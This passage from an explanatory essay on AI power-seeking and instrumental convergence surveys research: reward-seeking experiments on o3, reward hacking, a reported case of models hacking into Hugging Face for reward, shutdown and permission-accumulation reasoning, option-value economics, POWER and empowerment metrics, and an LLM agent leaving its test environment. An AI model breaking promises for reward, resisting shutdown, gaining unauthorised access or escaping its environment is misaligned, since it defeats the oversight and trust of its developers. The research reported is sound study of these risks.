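Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that wants to do what the developers intend, because both goals fit the training, like the two goals in CoinRun.

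Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite messages. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking its promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning:

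| Stage of training | Broke promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader therefore had a much larger effect late in training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, such as quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the effect changed comparatively little during training.

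These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend also may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward-hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to score points is reward-hacking, although it has no concept of a reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test but holds back because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. Meinke, one of Højmark's coauthors, argues that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight and badly when they expect the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

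A model could also seek reward as a means to something else. For example, it might seek a high score so that developers don't modify it, which would be a case of instrumental convergence. The experiment can't distinguish this from seeking the grader's approval for its own sake, since both make the model's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader rewards.

### Why training might favour one goal

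The power-seeking theorems are based on counting possible goals, but training reinforces some behaviors more than others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and reports experiments that support it across different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

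A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training has 12 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns a high reward in that round. A general strategy works in every environment and starts with a weight of 1. Each environment also has a trick that works only there and starts with a weight of 100.

If all 12 rounds use one environment, both strategies double 12 times and the trick stays ahead by 100 to 1. If the rounds are divided equally among four environments, each environment's trick doubles only three times, from 100 to 800. The general strategy still doubles 12 times, from 1 to 4,096, so it is ahead by about 5 to 1 in every environment. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start.

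However, variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. "Do what the developers want" is also a general strategy, and its weight doubles just as often while the grader rewards what the developers want. If the grader makes a mistake in two of the 12 rounds and rewards only reward-seeking in those rounds, reward-seeking gains a factor of four over good intentions. The starting weights matter too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the properties a model has before reinforcement learning affect what it becomes.

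This reasoning is very different from counting permutations. In the four-environment calculation, the tricks outnumber the general strategy and each starts with much more weight, but training makes the general strategy the most common. We also don't have to treat the model's values as a random draw, so Thorstad's objection doesn't apply. The prediction can still be wrong, but we can test it by changing the training and measuring what the model does.

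Even if a model seeks reward, whether it also seeks power depends on which rewards it cares about. A model that wants only a high score on its current task has a reason to avoid interruption only until the grader has scored its work. A model that wants as much reward as possible for as long as possible has the same reason as the far-sighted chess robot to stay on, and may also want to control the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process.

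Pursuing a single score can still lead a model to take more access than its developers intended. Meinke describes models that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high reward. Meinke argues that developers had surely not rewarded break-ins during training, so the models must have worked out for themselves that breaking in would help.

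## How often do everyday decisions meet the conditions?

Nobody appears to have measured how often real decisions meet the conditions of the power-seeking theorems. Tarsney offers only an informal judgement that real agents will "rarely if ever" face a choice where one option includes everything the other offers, because most choices involve trade-offs. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as conditional, but it scores what language models write and does not measure how common the conditions are.

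The closest available count is of irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and 0.8 percent, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. The data came from late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and the irreversible share may differ for other kinds of work.

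A low rate of irreversible calls can add up over a long task. If each of 100 calls had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, 55 percent of tasks would include at least one such call.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examines the tools available to agents rather than the calls they make, and labels 115 of 536 tools (21.5 percent) irreversible. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were higher. The figures for tools and for calls could still both be about right, since an agent can have a tool and hardly ever use it.

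Neither figure measures how often agents face the kind of choice the theorems describe. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, but the sender can usually still do almost everything they could do before. An agent can also lose options by doing nothing, such as by missing a deadline, which a count of irreversible calls would not include.

### A checklist

Without a count, we can still examine particular decisions. The theorems' formal conditions, together with the earlier results on costs and on how to group outcomes, suggest six questions:

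1. Is there a fork that the agent can't undo?
2. Does one branch open clearly more?
3. Does the goal register the differences among the extra outcomes?
4. Is the horizon long enough to use them?
5. Is the cost or penalty small?
6. Is the goal unknown, or only loosely tied to this setting?

If every answer is yes, we have good reason to expect the agent to take the branch with more options, even if we don't know its goal. A "no" weakens that prediction but doesn't support the opposite one. The last question is about what we know, not about the agent's situation. If we do know the goal, we can work out directly which branch serves it better, and that may still be the one with more options.

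Waghmare and Sufi give a useful test for the first question. To restore things exactly, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to bring it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An edit to a private file passes if the agent saved a copy first, but a public message fails even if the agent deletes it, because people may have read it. A saved copy isn't always enough, since restoring it can erase work a colleague has added in the meantime.

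### Six cases

| Case | Permanent fork? | One branch opens more? | Goal registers the extras? | Long enough horizon? | Small cost? | Goal unknown? | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-booking assistant | Yes, at payment | Yes, a refundable fare | A few of them | Yes | Sometimes | No | We know the goal |
| Coding agent with a compute budget | Yes, as it spends the budget | Yes, more compute | On hard tasks | Until the task ends | Depends on its permissions | Partly | Whether extra compute affects the goal |
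| Warehouse robot with a nightly shutdown | No | Slightly | If there is work at night | Yes | No | Partly | The shutdown is temporary |
| Fund choosing cash or a locked investment | Yes, while the lock lasts | Yes, cash | Yes | Yes | Depends on the return | No | The return it gives up |
| Person considering public office | Partly | No | Depends on the person | Yes | No | Partly | Each branch closes something |
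| State or firm with a chance of lasting dominance | Yes | Yes, if it succeeds | Mostly | Yes | Only if success is likely | Partly | The risk of failure |

Suppose a travel-booking assistant can buy a nonrefundable ticket for $300 or a refundable one for $360. If the traveller cancels with probability p, the refundable ticket costs 360(1 − p) on average, so it is cheaper when p is above 1/6. The assistant may therefore keep an option open, but the option belongs to the traveller, and whether it is worth the extra $60 depends on the traveller's plans. Nothing in the task gives the assistant a use for money or access of its own. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible step, such as a payment or a submitted form, can limit every later correction. This is a good reason for the assistant to check the dates with the traveller before it pays.

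More compute lets a coding agent make more attempts, but its goal may depend only on whether the program works. Suppose the agent has enough compute for ten independent attempts. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 percent, and doubling the compute adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each attempt has only a 2 percent chance, doubling the compute raises the overall chance from 18 to 33 percent. More compute therefore helps the agent substantially on a hard task but hardly at all on an easy one.

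The agent also has reason to save compute in the morning, when it doesn't know how hard the remaining work will be, but not in the last hour, because leftover compute is useless once the task ends. Taking more than its budget may carry a penalty. Anthropic found that 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In the same data, only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted longer than 45 minutes in early January 2026. But all of this assumes that the agent cares only about the present task. If training has given it a goal that extends to later tasks, any compute it could keep would still be useful after the day ends.

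Suppose a warehouse robot moves 100 boxes an hour and is switched on for 14 hours a day and off for 10. If orders come only during the day, staying on at night gains it nothing. If there are always boxes to move, staying on lets it move 1,000 more each night. But if staff respond by taking it out of service for a week, it moves 9,800 fewer. Staying on is then worthwhile only if the chance of that response is below about 10 percent.

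The robot can't switch itself back on, so it relies on staff to do so each morning. If they plan to scrap it one night, or to give it a different goal, that shutdown would permanently end its pursuit of its present goal. The robot can therefore have little reason to resist being switched off on most nights but a much stronger reason on that night.

Suppose a fund can lock up its money for a year and earn $8 per $100, or hold cash and earn $3. Holding cash also lets it take a better opportunity, worth a further $15, if one appears. If the probability of that is p, cash has the higher expected return when 3 + 15p > 8, which means p must be above 1/3. Cash is about the closest thing to an all-purpose resource in ordinary life, yet a fund that only wants to make money will often do better to give it up for the extra $5.

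Someone considering public office would gain the power to write laws and appoint people, but would lose privacy, free time and perhaps another career. Neither choice offers all the options of the other, so a general preference for having more options doesn't favour either. The person could also run and lose. In the earlier calculation with a penalty for failure, only 3 percent of random agents tried when their chance of success was one in four. We can expect people whose main aim is to change a particular law to run more often than that, but this prediction relies on knowing their aim.

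A state or firm seeking lasting dominance comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Dominance would be permanent and serve a very wide range of goals, and institutions can outlive the people who run them. Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power therefore applies, subject to its proviso about costs. If dominance is worth 0.95 to a state, its present position 0.6 and a failed attempt 0.1, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 59 percent. If the present position is worth 0.9, the threshold rises to 94 percent, so a state that is already secure and prosperous has much less reason to make the attempt.

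A rival can reverse this. If the rival would probably achieve dominance when the other side holds back, holding back might be worth only 0.3, and the threshold falls to about 24 percent. Two states that both prefer the status quo could then each have reason to try for dominance, because each expects the other to. Agreements that let each side verify the other's restraint would raise the threshold again.

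### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about the facts makes the refundable ticket and the fund's cash useful to agents whose goals we know. Economists have studied this kind of flexibility since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to natural environments. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. Developing land now is permanent, while preserving it leaves the choice open until the second period, when we know how much each use is worth.

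Let P be the later benefit of preserving the land and D the later benefit of developing it. For someone who preserves the land at first, being able to learn before making the second choice is worth

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This is never negative, because the person can ignore what they learn.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example with a forest. Preserving it in both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing it now is worth 200. Then the choices are worth:

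- Preserving the forest for good: (320 + 60)/2 = 190.
- Clearing it now: 200.
- Waiting, then preserving it only if it is valuable: (320 + 140)/2 = 230.

An analyst who compares only the two permanent choices would clear the forest, although waiting is better. But if nothing can be learned in the meantime, waiting is worth at most 190 and clearing the forest now is best. Waiting also stops being worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by more than 30. Irreversibility therefore justifies delay only when there is something worth learning and waiting doesn't reduce the payoff too much.

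The formula gives a value of 40 for learning in this example. Fisher argues that the formula is equivalent to a measure from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, in which a firm can build a factory now or first see whether prices rise. That measure is how much more waiting is worth than the best permanent choice, which here is 30. The two agree only if preserving the forest would be at least as good as clearing it even without new information. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as separate concepts, which seems right.

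The formula's first term resembles POWER, since both average the best result an agent can get. POWER averages over possible goals, while this term averages over possible facts under a single goal. An agent may therefore have reason to keep its options open even when we know exactly what it wants, so a "no" to the last question on the checklist doesn't imply that the agent will give up options.

Sometimes no option keeps all the others open. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. The value of waiting also varies a great deal. The OECD reports that in a study of Costa Rican forests, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing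 before they could learn more was over 75 percent of what they would pay for improvements.

People can also be uncertain about their own future goals. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices among sets of options from which a person will later pick one. A person has a preference for flexibility if they always find a set at least as good as any part of it. For example, someone booking a restaurant for next week might prefer a menu with fish and pasta to a menu with only one, although they will eat only one dish.

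Kreps showed that we can represent such choices as those of a person who is uncertain about their future tastes. Suppose the diner is equally likely to want only fish or only pasta, and getting the right dish is worth 1. A menu with one dish is then worth 0.5, and a menu with both is worth 1. Each value is again an average of best results, taken over the diner's possible tastes instead of the possible reward functions used in POWER. But the theorem assumes a preference for flexibility and derives this representation from it, so it doesn't show that people or machines have that preference.

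*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the analysis to agents that sometimes prefer commitment. Someone on a diet might choose a restaurant that serves no cake because they expect they would order cake if it were on the menu. Tarsney's results exclude such cases by assuming that agents are certain their utilities won't change. An agent that expects to have different goals later may have reason to remove options that its later self would use badly.

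### What people pay to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested whether people keep options open even when doing so lowers their earnings. Participants played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click paid a small random amount of money. They had a fixed number of clicks, and moving to another room used one up. For some participants, all the doors stayed available. For the others, each click shrank the doors to the two rooms they weren't using, and a door they ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good.

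In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents per click. People changed rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when they could vanish. Switching cost these groups 8 and 14 percent of what they would have earned by staying in one room. The participants didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so some of this switching could have been a sensible way to compare them.

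The second experiment, with 105 people, tested that explanation. Some participants had a practice round, and others learned in advance that all the rooms had the same average. Both groups switched less overall than people without this information, but the threat of losing a door had about the same effect on switching. People facing vanishing doors were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back, which used three clicks to get one more sample. In the third experiment, with 86 people, the effect persisted even among participants who had to pay an extra 3 cents per switch.

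The last experiment involved 91 people and rooms with different average payoffs. To distinguish a desire for flexibility from a dislike of loss, it let some participants bring back a vanished door. One group could do this for free, so they lost nothing when a door vanished. They still changed rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for people whose doors never vanished and 12.8 for people who couldn't bring a door back. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were mainly avoiding the experience of losing an option.

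These results are weak evidence for instrumental convergence as the theorems describe it. The participants clearly wanted to earn money, and the extra doors did little or nothing to help. An optimal agent that knew the payoffs would pick the best room and let the other doors close. The experiments show that people can hold on to options for a reason unrelated to their usefulness, so when a person or organisation keeps an option open, we can't assume that a wide range of goals would favour doing the same.

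### Cheap options and great power

Saving a copy of a file before editing it takes almost no effort, and the agent can then restore the original as well as do nearly everything it could have done without the copy. This is close to Tarsney's case in which one option set includes another. Tarsney compares this idealised case to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse, which is useful even though information is never literally free. The same reasoning covers charging a battery, keeping a receipt or asking before a payment. A person or agent with ordinary goals has reason to do these things if there is some chance that the option will matter and the effort is small enough to justify it.

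Great power is different partly because each further option usually adds less. If option values are independent and uniform, as before, a second option raises an agent's expected best result from 0.5 to 0.667, while a tenth raises it only from 0.9 to 0.909. If acquiring each further option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, it should stop at nine options, and if the reduction is 0.001, it should stop at 31. It never keeps adding options without limit, although an agent with an open-ended goal wouldn't face the same falling returns.

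In practice, the sacrifice needed to gain power also tends to rise, because other people resist attempts to gain it at their expense. This fits Thorstad's observation that few people pursue great power at others' expense. But this pattern depends partly on how much humans must sacrifice and what they value. A very capable agent might have to sacrifice less than we do for many options, as in the step from 0.01 to 0.001, and it might not share the values that make most people find domination unappealing.

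A weak tendency can also build up over many small decisions. Suppose an agent has a 52 percent chance of gaining one permission in each task and otherwise loses one. A single task is almost a coin toss, but after 1,000 independent tasks the agent has a net gain of 40 permissions on average, and there is about an 89 percent chance that it has more than it started with.

This result depends on the tasks being independent. Suppose 52 percent of possible goals favour gaining a permission. An agent with a single fixed goal that faces the same choice every day will make the same decision each time, so the 52 percent is the share of such agents that accumulate permissions, not the rate at which any one of them does so. The coin-toss picture fits better when an agent gets a new goal with each task, as an assistant does when it works for many different users. The build-up also requires permissions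 to carry over between tasks, and operators can prevent that by cancelling them whenever a task ends.

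## How can a given environment be tested by calculation?

A person can see which branch of a simple decision, such as buying a refundable ticket, leaves more options open, but can't do this by eye for an environment with hundreds of states. A computer can make the comparison from a list of the states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each state.

### Searching for a copy

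Turner and colleagues' theorems depend on whether one set of options contains a copy of another. To check this for two actions, a and a′, at the same state:

1. List the visit distributions open to the agent after each action.
2. Look for a relabelling, made only of swaps between pairs of states, that turns every distribution after a′ into one of the distributions after a.
3. Check the theorem's other conditions, such as whether the agent can reach the states beyond the fork by another route.
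4. To show that the tendency is strict, find an option after a that lies outside the copy and is strictly best for some reward function. Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, can settle this at any given discount rate.

In the two-room example there are 764 ways to swap pairs among the eight states, including the one that leaves every state alone. Most can be ruled out immediately, because every trip to the left passes through L₀ first and every trip to the right through R₀, so a relabelling that works must swap those two. We can then swap L₁ and L₂ with R₁ and R₂ in either order, and both work. With 20 states there are about 24 billion ways to swap pairs, so trying them all becomes impractical. The list of options also grows quickly. An agent with four moves in each of 20 squares has about a trillion policies, although many produce the same visits.

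Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, studied the closely related problem of finding symmetries in a Markov decision process, the formal name for an environment of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. A symmetry here is a relabelling of states and actions that leaves the whole environment unchanged. They proved that finding these symmetries is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) links the search for symmetries in games to the same problem, even for two players with opposed interests. *On computational complexity of automorphism groups in classical planning* shows that finding symmetries in planning tasks is at least as hard as graph isomorphism.

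Programs for graph isomorphism are often fast in practice, though the one Narayanamurthy and Ravindran used can take exponential time in the worst case. They tried it on a football game with an attacker and a defender moving on a grid. The program reached its size limit on an 11 by 10 grid, where the game has 11,990 states.

The football game also shows how easily an exact match fails. The program found no symmetry about the pitch's centre line, although the pitch looks symmetric. When the attacker ran into the defender, the game always restarted from the same position, which was not its own mirror image. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran changed the rule so that the game restarted from that position or its mirror image with equal probability, and the symmetry appeared. The program also found symmetries they hadn't thought of. For example, a player beside the northern wall can move north or stand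 still with the same result.

The power-seeking theorems require a different kind of match, in which one part of the environment contains a copy of another. In the two-room environment, the right room contains a copy of the left, although the environment as a whole has no left-right symmetry. Finding a copy of one network inside a larger one is harder in general than comparing two whole networks, and no known fast method always works.

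It is often easier to guess a relabelling and check it. Turner and colleagues suggest looking for repeated structure. For example, if a robot can move freely around three similar rooms, its position consists of a room number and a place in the room, so changing the room number turns the long-run patterns of one room into those of another. In *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a person proposes a symmetry and the method tests whether recorded data fit it. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran add that a symmetry found in a small version of an environment might hold in a larger one.

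*Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* also describes earlier work on approximate matches, with bounds on how much performance the approximation can lose. Such bounds might help extend the power-seeking theorems to small mismatches, such as probabilities of 0.8 and 0.79. For now, a failed search doesn't tell us which option would be best for most goals.

### Drawing goals at random

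We can also estimate the vote directly, by drawing many goals and working out what each one favours. This needs no symmetry:

1. Choose a discount rate γ and a distribution D of reward functions.
2. Draw a reward function R from D.
3. Find the value of every state by *value iteration*. Start with V(s) = 0 for every state and repeatedly replace V(s) with R(s) + γ × (the highest expected V of the next state, over the available actions), until the values almost stop changing.
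4. At the state of interest, record which action leads to the highest expected value. Record ties separately.
5. Record (1 − γ)/γ × (V(s) − R(s)), which is this goal's contribution to POWER.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The share of draws for which an action is best estimates its optimality probability, and the average of the numbers from step 5 estimates POWER.

Suppose one draw of rewards in the two-room example, at γ = 0.9, gives L₀ and R₀ 0.2, L₁ 0.5, L₂ 0.9, R₁ 0.3, R₂ 0.8 and shutdown 0.6. Value iteration gives entering the left room a value of about 6.6, entering the right room 7.4 and shutdown 6. This draw therefore counts as one in which going right is optimal, and it contributes 0.74 to the estimate of POWER at the start. Both results are worth recording because the action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for fewer goals, as with college and trade school.

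Each pass of value iteration multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the calculation takes longer for far-sighted agents, whose γ is close to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, getting every value to within 0.001 takes at most 88 passes at γ = 0.9 and 1,146 at γ = 0.99. If two actions' values differ by less than the remaining error, the program may record the wrong action as best.

The number of draws determines how far luck can move the estimate. If the true share is p, an estimate from n draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Take the earlier case in which 70 percent of goals favour staying on, despite a risk of damage. With 1,000 draws,

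√(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) ≈ 0.0145,

or about 0.015, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.67 and 0.73. That is easily enough to show a majority. If the true share were 0.51, it would take about 10,000 draws to put it even two standard errors above one half.

Turner and colleagues have published code that computes POWER and optimality probability in small environments without randomness, for independent uniform rewards. Gladstone AI, the company behind Harris and Suo's maze simulations, has released POWERplay, a Python tool that estimates POWER in small environments with one or more agents. It includes worked examples and can reproduce the figures from those simulations. Users can also design their own environments, so it is a convenient place to start.

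Sampled goals have been useful in larger environments too. Turner's dissertation describes *attainable utility preservation*, a method that rewards an agent for doing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. Randomly generated goals were enough to make agents behave cautiously in small grids. The method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by simple rules. A sample of goals can therefore be used to detect a loss of options even if it doesn't include the goal the designers wanted.

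### Changing the assumed goals

A single run of the algorithm gives the share under one distribution of goals. To see whether the result comes from the environment or the distribution, we have to repeat the calculation with other distributions. We can cluster rewards near the top or bottom of their range, give similar states similar rewards, or make rewards depend on a few features. We can also shuffle one list of rewards among the states many times to estimate the share among its permutations.

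The earlier shutdown example with two kinds of damage shows why this matters. It has six outcomes: being off, the two kinds of damage, and three that an agent can aim for if it stays on. The result depends heavily on the assumed goals:

| Assumed goals | Favour staying on | Favour shutdown | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform values | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| The agent wants only one of the six outcomes | 83% | 17% | 0% |
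| The agent wants only to avoid one of the six outcomes | 17% | 33% | 50% |

Someone who tried only the first two distributions would conclude that staying on is the better choice for most goals. More draws wouldn't reveal the problem, because the standard error measures only sampling variation under the assumed distribution.

A verdict that changes in this way is weak evidence about an agent whose goal is unknown, because it depends on an unchecked assumption. It can still be useful if we know roughly what kind of goal the agent has. For example, if we know that a machine's main task is to prevent one particular accident, the last row is the relevant one. A verdict that stays the same under many different distributions is stronger evidence, but it is not a proof, because an untested distribution might reverse it. The theorems, by contrast, cover every distribution.

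### Drawing what causes what

*Causal influence diagrams* are designed for environments where we know what affects what but not by how much. A diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility, and nodes for other variables, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that chooses which posts to show someone and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The part of their diagram that matters here is:

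- posts → user's opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to get more clicks. To test whether the system has an incentive to change them, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*. The test keeps an optimal policy's decision but gives one variable, X, the value it would have had under some other decision. If this changes the expected utility for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

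Suppose the system can show political or apolitical posts. Users click on political posts 30 percent of the time and apolitical posts 25 percent of the time, so showing political posts is optimal. Political posts also change the user's opinions. If the user saw political posts but kept the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones, they would click only 20 percent of the time. The system therefore gains from changing the user's opinions, so it has an instrumental control incentive on them.

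Everitt and colleagues prove that we can work out where such an incentive is possible from the diagram alone. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, the decision can't affect the utility by way of X, whatever the numbers are. If the path exists, we can always choose numbers that produce an incentive.

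The criterion is therefore conclusive only when it rules out an incentive. If the user would click 30 percent of the time whether or not their opinions had changed, there would be no incentive. If the two rates were 30 and 29.9 percent, there would be a very small one. The diagram is the same in each case. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strengths of different incentives.

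The path also doesn't show in which direction the agent will try to change the variable. For the chess robot, the path runs from its choice to block the switch or allow shutdown, through whether it is on or off, to its utility. A robot that wanted only to be off would have the same path. To study instrumental convergence, we could draw a diagram for each of many goals and see whether the same variable keeps appearing on the path. This would identify a variable that many goals give an agent reason to control, but we would still need numbers to find out how many of those goals favour having more of it.

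The method is more immediately useful for design. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward, so the path through opinions disappears. The system still has an incentive to choose posts with many predicted clicks. The design works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would do, without including the effect of posts the user has already seen.

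An agent can also do harm without an incentive to. If a robot breaks a vase because it is in the way, and the robot's utility doesn't depend on the vase, the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the vase. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the same kind of path is necessary for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally, so the test is better suited to finding what an agent might aim at than everything it might damage.

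The modeller has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues note that these often follow from how developers design the agent and its objective, but causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. Their theorems cover only one decision, so the modeller must first assume how the agent will make later decisions. PyCID, a free Python package, implements the diagrams.

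### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its future without using goals at all. Let A be a sequence of n actions and S the state that follows. The *mutual information* I(A; S) is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the state. Empowerment is the largest value this can take when the agent starts from state s:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing the actions at random.

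Engineers call this quantity the *channel capacity*, because it also measures how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message sent, and the later state is the message received. An agent that can pick any of four rooms with certainty has an empowerment of 2 bits. If its choice doesn't affect which room it reaches, its empowerment is 0. If it has two buttons, each of which turns on the intended light with probability 0.8 and the other light otherwise, its empowerment is about 0.28 bits. At a probability of 0.79, this falls to 0.26 bits. Small irregularities therefore change empowerment only slightly, whereas they can destroy an exact copy. The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by adjusting the probabilities of the actions step by step.

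Turner and colleagues give cases in which empowerment misjudges control. In one, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the number of steps grows. Another case compares two environments in which an agent passes through a black state and then a red one. In the first environment, choosing the black state also determines the red state, while in the second the agent can choose them separately.

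Suppose there are two black states and two red ones. In both environments, the agent can reach two states after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. But it has more control in the second environment, where it can have both its favourite black state and its favourite red state. If each state's reward is independent and uniform and the agent collects each reward once, its best total averages 1.33 in the second environment and 1.23 in the first. POWER reflects this difference, and Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment might too if it measured influence over whole sequences of states instead of the state at one moment.

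### Options the agent cannot find

POWER has its own weakness, which is that it counts options no real agent could find, such as picking the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues' version for imperfect agents avoids this. Let pol be a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow. Then

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[value of following pol(R, γ) from the next state],

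where E averages over reward functions and over the next state. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Recall the agent that chooses between one side with two terminal states that are easy to find and another with three, two of which are almost impossible to find. For a far-sighted agent with independent uniform rewards, POWER at the starting point grows as the agent learns:

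| What the agent knows | What it does | POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Acts at random | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two hidden actions | Picks the best of three states | 3/4 |
| Everything | Picks the best of five states | 5/6 |

An agent can therefore gain power by learning, without moving. Learning can also change which action is power-seeking, as finding the hidden actions does here. A test of one version of an agent may not apply to a more capable version in the same environment.

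We can estimate this quantity by keeping the sampling algorithm but replacing value iteration with the agent's own planning or learning, then measuring how well the resulting policy does. If an agent has to be trained separately for each goal, 1,000 draws require 1,000 training runs. A language model that follows instructions is easier to test, because each new goal needs only a new prompt.

### Estimates for language-model agents

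In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) apply empowerment to agents that read and write text. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is the average mutual information between an agent's action and a later state. The number of steps to that later state is random, and distant states count for less, much as with a discount rate. Unlike the original measure, this one uses the actions the agent actually takes instead of the most informative ones available. An agent that always took the same action in a given situation would therefore score zero, however much control it had. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agents many different goals.

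Counting states doesn't work well with text, because two different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, instead turns each observation and action into an embedding. It then trains a network to distinguish what happened later in a run from what happened in other runs, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The more the action helps the network tell them apart, the higher the estimate of the agent's empowerment.

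EELMA was first tested where the right answer could be calculated, in a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Its estimates ranked in nearly the same order as the true values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the descriptions of the grid were reworded, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for ordinary counting.

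Agents with more effective empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. When Song and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They also tested four models on WebArena, which consists of realistic copies of websites. On three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment and performance had correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, though each correlation is based on only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

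The exceptions show what the measure leaves out:

- On a shopping site, more influence didn't go with better performance. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents' difficulty was reasoning about prices, not getting around the site.
- On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model left the test environment for real websites in 40 percent of its runs. It reached many different pages, which raised its score, but did poorly at its tasks.
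- In a customer-service test for a shop, the smallest models scored highest. They made up invalid commands and got many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

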